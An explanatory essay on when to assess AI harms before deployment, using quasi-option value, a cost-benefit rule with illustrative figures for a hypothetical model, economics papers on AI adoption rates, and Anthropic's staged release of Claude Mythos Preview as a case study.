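Economists worked out the value of keeping options open in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions that nobody can undo. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their reasoning with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Here is a version with simpler, invented figures:

1. Clearing the forest now earns $50 million in this period and $50 million in the next, or $100 million in total.
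2. Keeping it earns $20 million in this period. In the next, it is equally likely to be worth $120 million, perhaps because it contains a valuable plant, or nothing. Keeping it for good is therefore worth 20 + 60 = $80 million on average.
3. If the owner has to choose now, clearing is better.
4. But the owner could keep the forest for one period, find out what it is worth, and then decide. A valuable forest would earn $120 million, and the owner would clear a worthless one for $50 million. On average, this plan is worth 20 + (½ × 120) + (½ × 50) = $105 million.

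Waiting beats the next-best choice by $5 million, a difference economists call the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this result holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. It does require the owner to learn something by waiting, so an owner who would know no more next period should clear the forest immediately.

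In this example, waiting means putting off the irreversible step. But people who want to leave AI assessments until deployment often mean that the developer should go ahead and others should study the results. Publishing Larch's weights before assessing them would be like clearing the forest before finding out what was in it. The theory supports delaying irreversible steps, but it gives no general reason to delay assessment.

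Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD's example is climate change, where postponing action avoids spending that can't be recovered but lets the planet keep warming. Similarly, if Larch could help doctors find a treatment, some patients might die while its developer waited for more evidence.

### A rule for assessing early

A simple rule is to assess a harm now, without waiting for the next checkpoint, if

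P × L × R > C + F

- P is the chance that the harm happens, or becomes unavoidable, before the next checkpoint.
- L is the size of the loss.
- R is the share of that risk that an early assessment would remove.
- C is the cost of the assessment and of acting on it.
- F is the expected cost of false alarms, which is the chance of one multiplied by the cost of reacting to it.

This rule resembles Judge Hand's formula for negligence, except that harm after the next checkpoint doesn't count if the later assessment could still prevent it. An inaccurate early assessment does badly under the rule because it removes less of the risk and raises more false alarms.

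The table applies the rule to two of the eight harms. All the figures are illustrative, and the chance of theft is lower than the 6% in the earlier example.

| | Stolen weights | Biased loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Early assessment | Before pre-training | During training |
| Next checkpoint | Safety review just before release | The bank's test before it launches its application |
| P | 2% | 1%, in case bank staff start using Larch before the test |
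| L | $1 billion | $5 million |
| R | 50% | 10% |
| Expected saving, P × L × R | $10 million | $5,000 |
| C | $2 million | $500,000 |
| F | $2 million (10% chance of a needless $20 million delay) | $300,000 (30% chance of a needless $1 million change) |
| Decision | Assess early | Wait |

The answers differ mainly because of when each harm can happen and what the developer can know beforehand, though the two losses also differ greatly in size. Even if biased loans could cost $500 million, the expected saving would be $500,000, against costs of $800,000. Almost no loan decisions happen before the bank's test, and the developer would have to guess how the bank planned to use Larch, which makes R low and false alarms likely. Theft, in contrast, can happen before release, and the developer can check its own security without knowing anything about its customers.

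For the loans, waiting means holding off until the bank is about to launch its application. The next checkpoint after that might be a year away. If there were a 20% chance of $5 million in harm during that year, a test that removed 60% of the risk would save $600,000 on average. The test would be well worth doing if it cost $200,000, including the cost of false alarms.

The rule leaves out the money saved by fixing some faults early. Suppose a general test for bias costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $1 million to fix during training but $5 million after release. The test would save $200,000 on average, so the developer should run it even though the bank hasn't made any loan decisions with Larch yet.

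### When the probability could be wrong by a factor of ten

Nobody can estimate the chance of theft precisely. If the true figure were 0.2%, the early assessment would save only $1 million and cost $4 million. If it were 20%, the assessment would save $100 million. The developer could easily make the wrong choice, but an unnecessary assessment would waste only $3 million, while skipping a necessary one could mean losing $96 million.

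If 0.2%, 2% and 20% were equally likely, the average chance of theft would be 7.4% and the expected saving $37 million. The uncertainty strengthens the case for early assessment, because the highest figure raises the average. A sceptic could reply that equal weights are arbitrary. Someone who gave 90% of the weight to 0.2% and the rest to 2% would get an average of 0.38%, and could reasonably wait.

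The developer only has to judge whether the average probability of theft is above or below 0.8%, where early assessment breaks even at these costs. For the loans, a tenfold increase in the probability would raise the saving to only $50,000, so the developer should still wait.

### How fast should society adopt AI?

Economists have studied the closely related question of how quickly society should adopt AI while still learning about its harms. They reach different answers, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

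Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy where each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and after a disaster some industries can't switch back. The more capable the technology has become by then, the greater the damage. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, however few industries are using it. Under these assumptions, adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later.

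One numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so after 20 years without one the chance has fallen to about 8%. Each industry using the new technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back to the old one. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

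Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly, but only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces in benefits. The potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come. In industries where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that these conclusions depend on their assumptions, most importantly that people learn about the danger simply by waiting, without having to use the technology.

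*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes in its main model that regulators discover harm only when people use AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose a year of widespread use brings $1 billion in benefits, but there is a 40% chance that the technology is harmful and also does $3 billion of damage. The first year then has an expected loss of $0.2 billion, since 1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2.

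But after that year, everyone knows whether the technology is harmful. If it is safe, they keep using it and gain another $1 billion, and if not, they stop. The second year is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 = $0.6 billion on average, for a total expected gain of $0.4 billion over both years. If nobody could stop, the second year would bring another expected loss, and society would do better not to start.

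Gans finds that the need to learn favours faster adoption when adoption can be reversed. When it can't, a regulator who would otherwise have allowed full use immediately should start more cautiously, and one who would have refused may have reason to allow a small trial.

He calls the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning". It works well if a product behaves much the same in a laboratory as in ordinary use, but less well if people change their behaviour in response to it. Testers can find out before release whether Larch gives useful advice on pathogens, so the developer should hold it back until they have the results. But they can only find out whether it makes people lonely over a year by letting people use it, which is a good reason for a limited trial that the developer can stop.

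*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers a company that privately disagrees with the regulator about the danger, which neither of the other papers does. It assumes that the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society and bears only part of the harm. The developer can first try its product on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. If there is little uncertainty about harm, the regulator should allow full release at once. Otherwise, it should require a limited trial and use the results to decide whether to allow release or require withdrawal.

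Charging the developer for the harm works less well in this model. An optimistic developer expects a small bill, and the regulator can't correct for that without knowing what the developer believes. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found that requiring approval or testing was not enough to achieve the best outcome. The 2026 policy combines the two. However, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, Rebelo thinks mandatory trials for every algorithm could do more harm than good by adding red tape to "trivial deviations" from existing products.

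Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that if a release cannot be reversed, the regulator should skip the trial and simply allow or forbid the release at the start. But they represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so nothing learned in the first period can help. In practice, a trial can still be useful before an irreversible release. Larch's developer, for example, could offer access over the internet for a few months before deciding whether to publish the weights.

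### The staged release of Claude Mythos Preview

The practical compromise is a staged release, in which a developer first gives access to a small group, then widens it as evidence and safeguards improve. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of this kind of trial.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and change complex software, so the company couldn't easily remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one.

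Anthropic gave a small group of partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, access to its Mythos model so that they could look for flaws in their own products first (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026)). It said in the model's system card that it would apply what it learned to the release of later models and the design of their safeguards. It also planned to refine new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

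Access later grew to several hundred organisations, most of them involved in infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to another model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Organisations that Anthropic had already approved got the less restricted version, Mythos 5.

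The restricted stage could reveal a lot about defence. Partners could learn which flaws the model found in real products, how many of its reports were wrong, and how long repairs took. They could also fix some of those flaws before the public had access to a similar model. Anthropic could see what skilled security staff needed from the model and which of their requests looked like attacks.

But Anthropic had chosen the partners because it trusted them, so their behaviour was weak evidence of how determined criminals would try to get round the safeguards. *Project Glasswing*, an unofficial summary of the system card, adds that Anthropic monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but didn't block their requests. The trial therefore couldn't show how well blocking would work or how often it would stop legitimate work. Stopping legitimate work is a false alarm in the sense of the rule above,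 and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's warning that Fable 5's precautions were imperfect and could get in the way of some uses.

Nine weeks with security specialists also couldn't provide much evidence about effects on lonely users, loan applicants or jobs. The restriction did not protect the weights on Anthropic's own computers, or prevent harm during testing, which had already happened in January. And because Fable 5 was a different model from Mythos Preview, even good evidence from the partners might not have fully applied to it.

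Keeping the model restricted also hindered defenders. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cybersecurity tools, but only a few hundred had access to the model. Once criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere, the restriction mainly hinders defenders. At the time, though, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release.

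Anthropic chose the partners, judged the results and decided when to move to the next stage. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator makes the final decision because developers tend to be too optimistic. A staged release run entirely by the developer can produce the same evidence, but the developer still decides whether that evidence is good enough.
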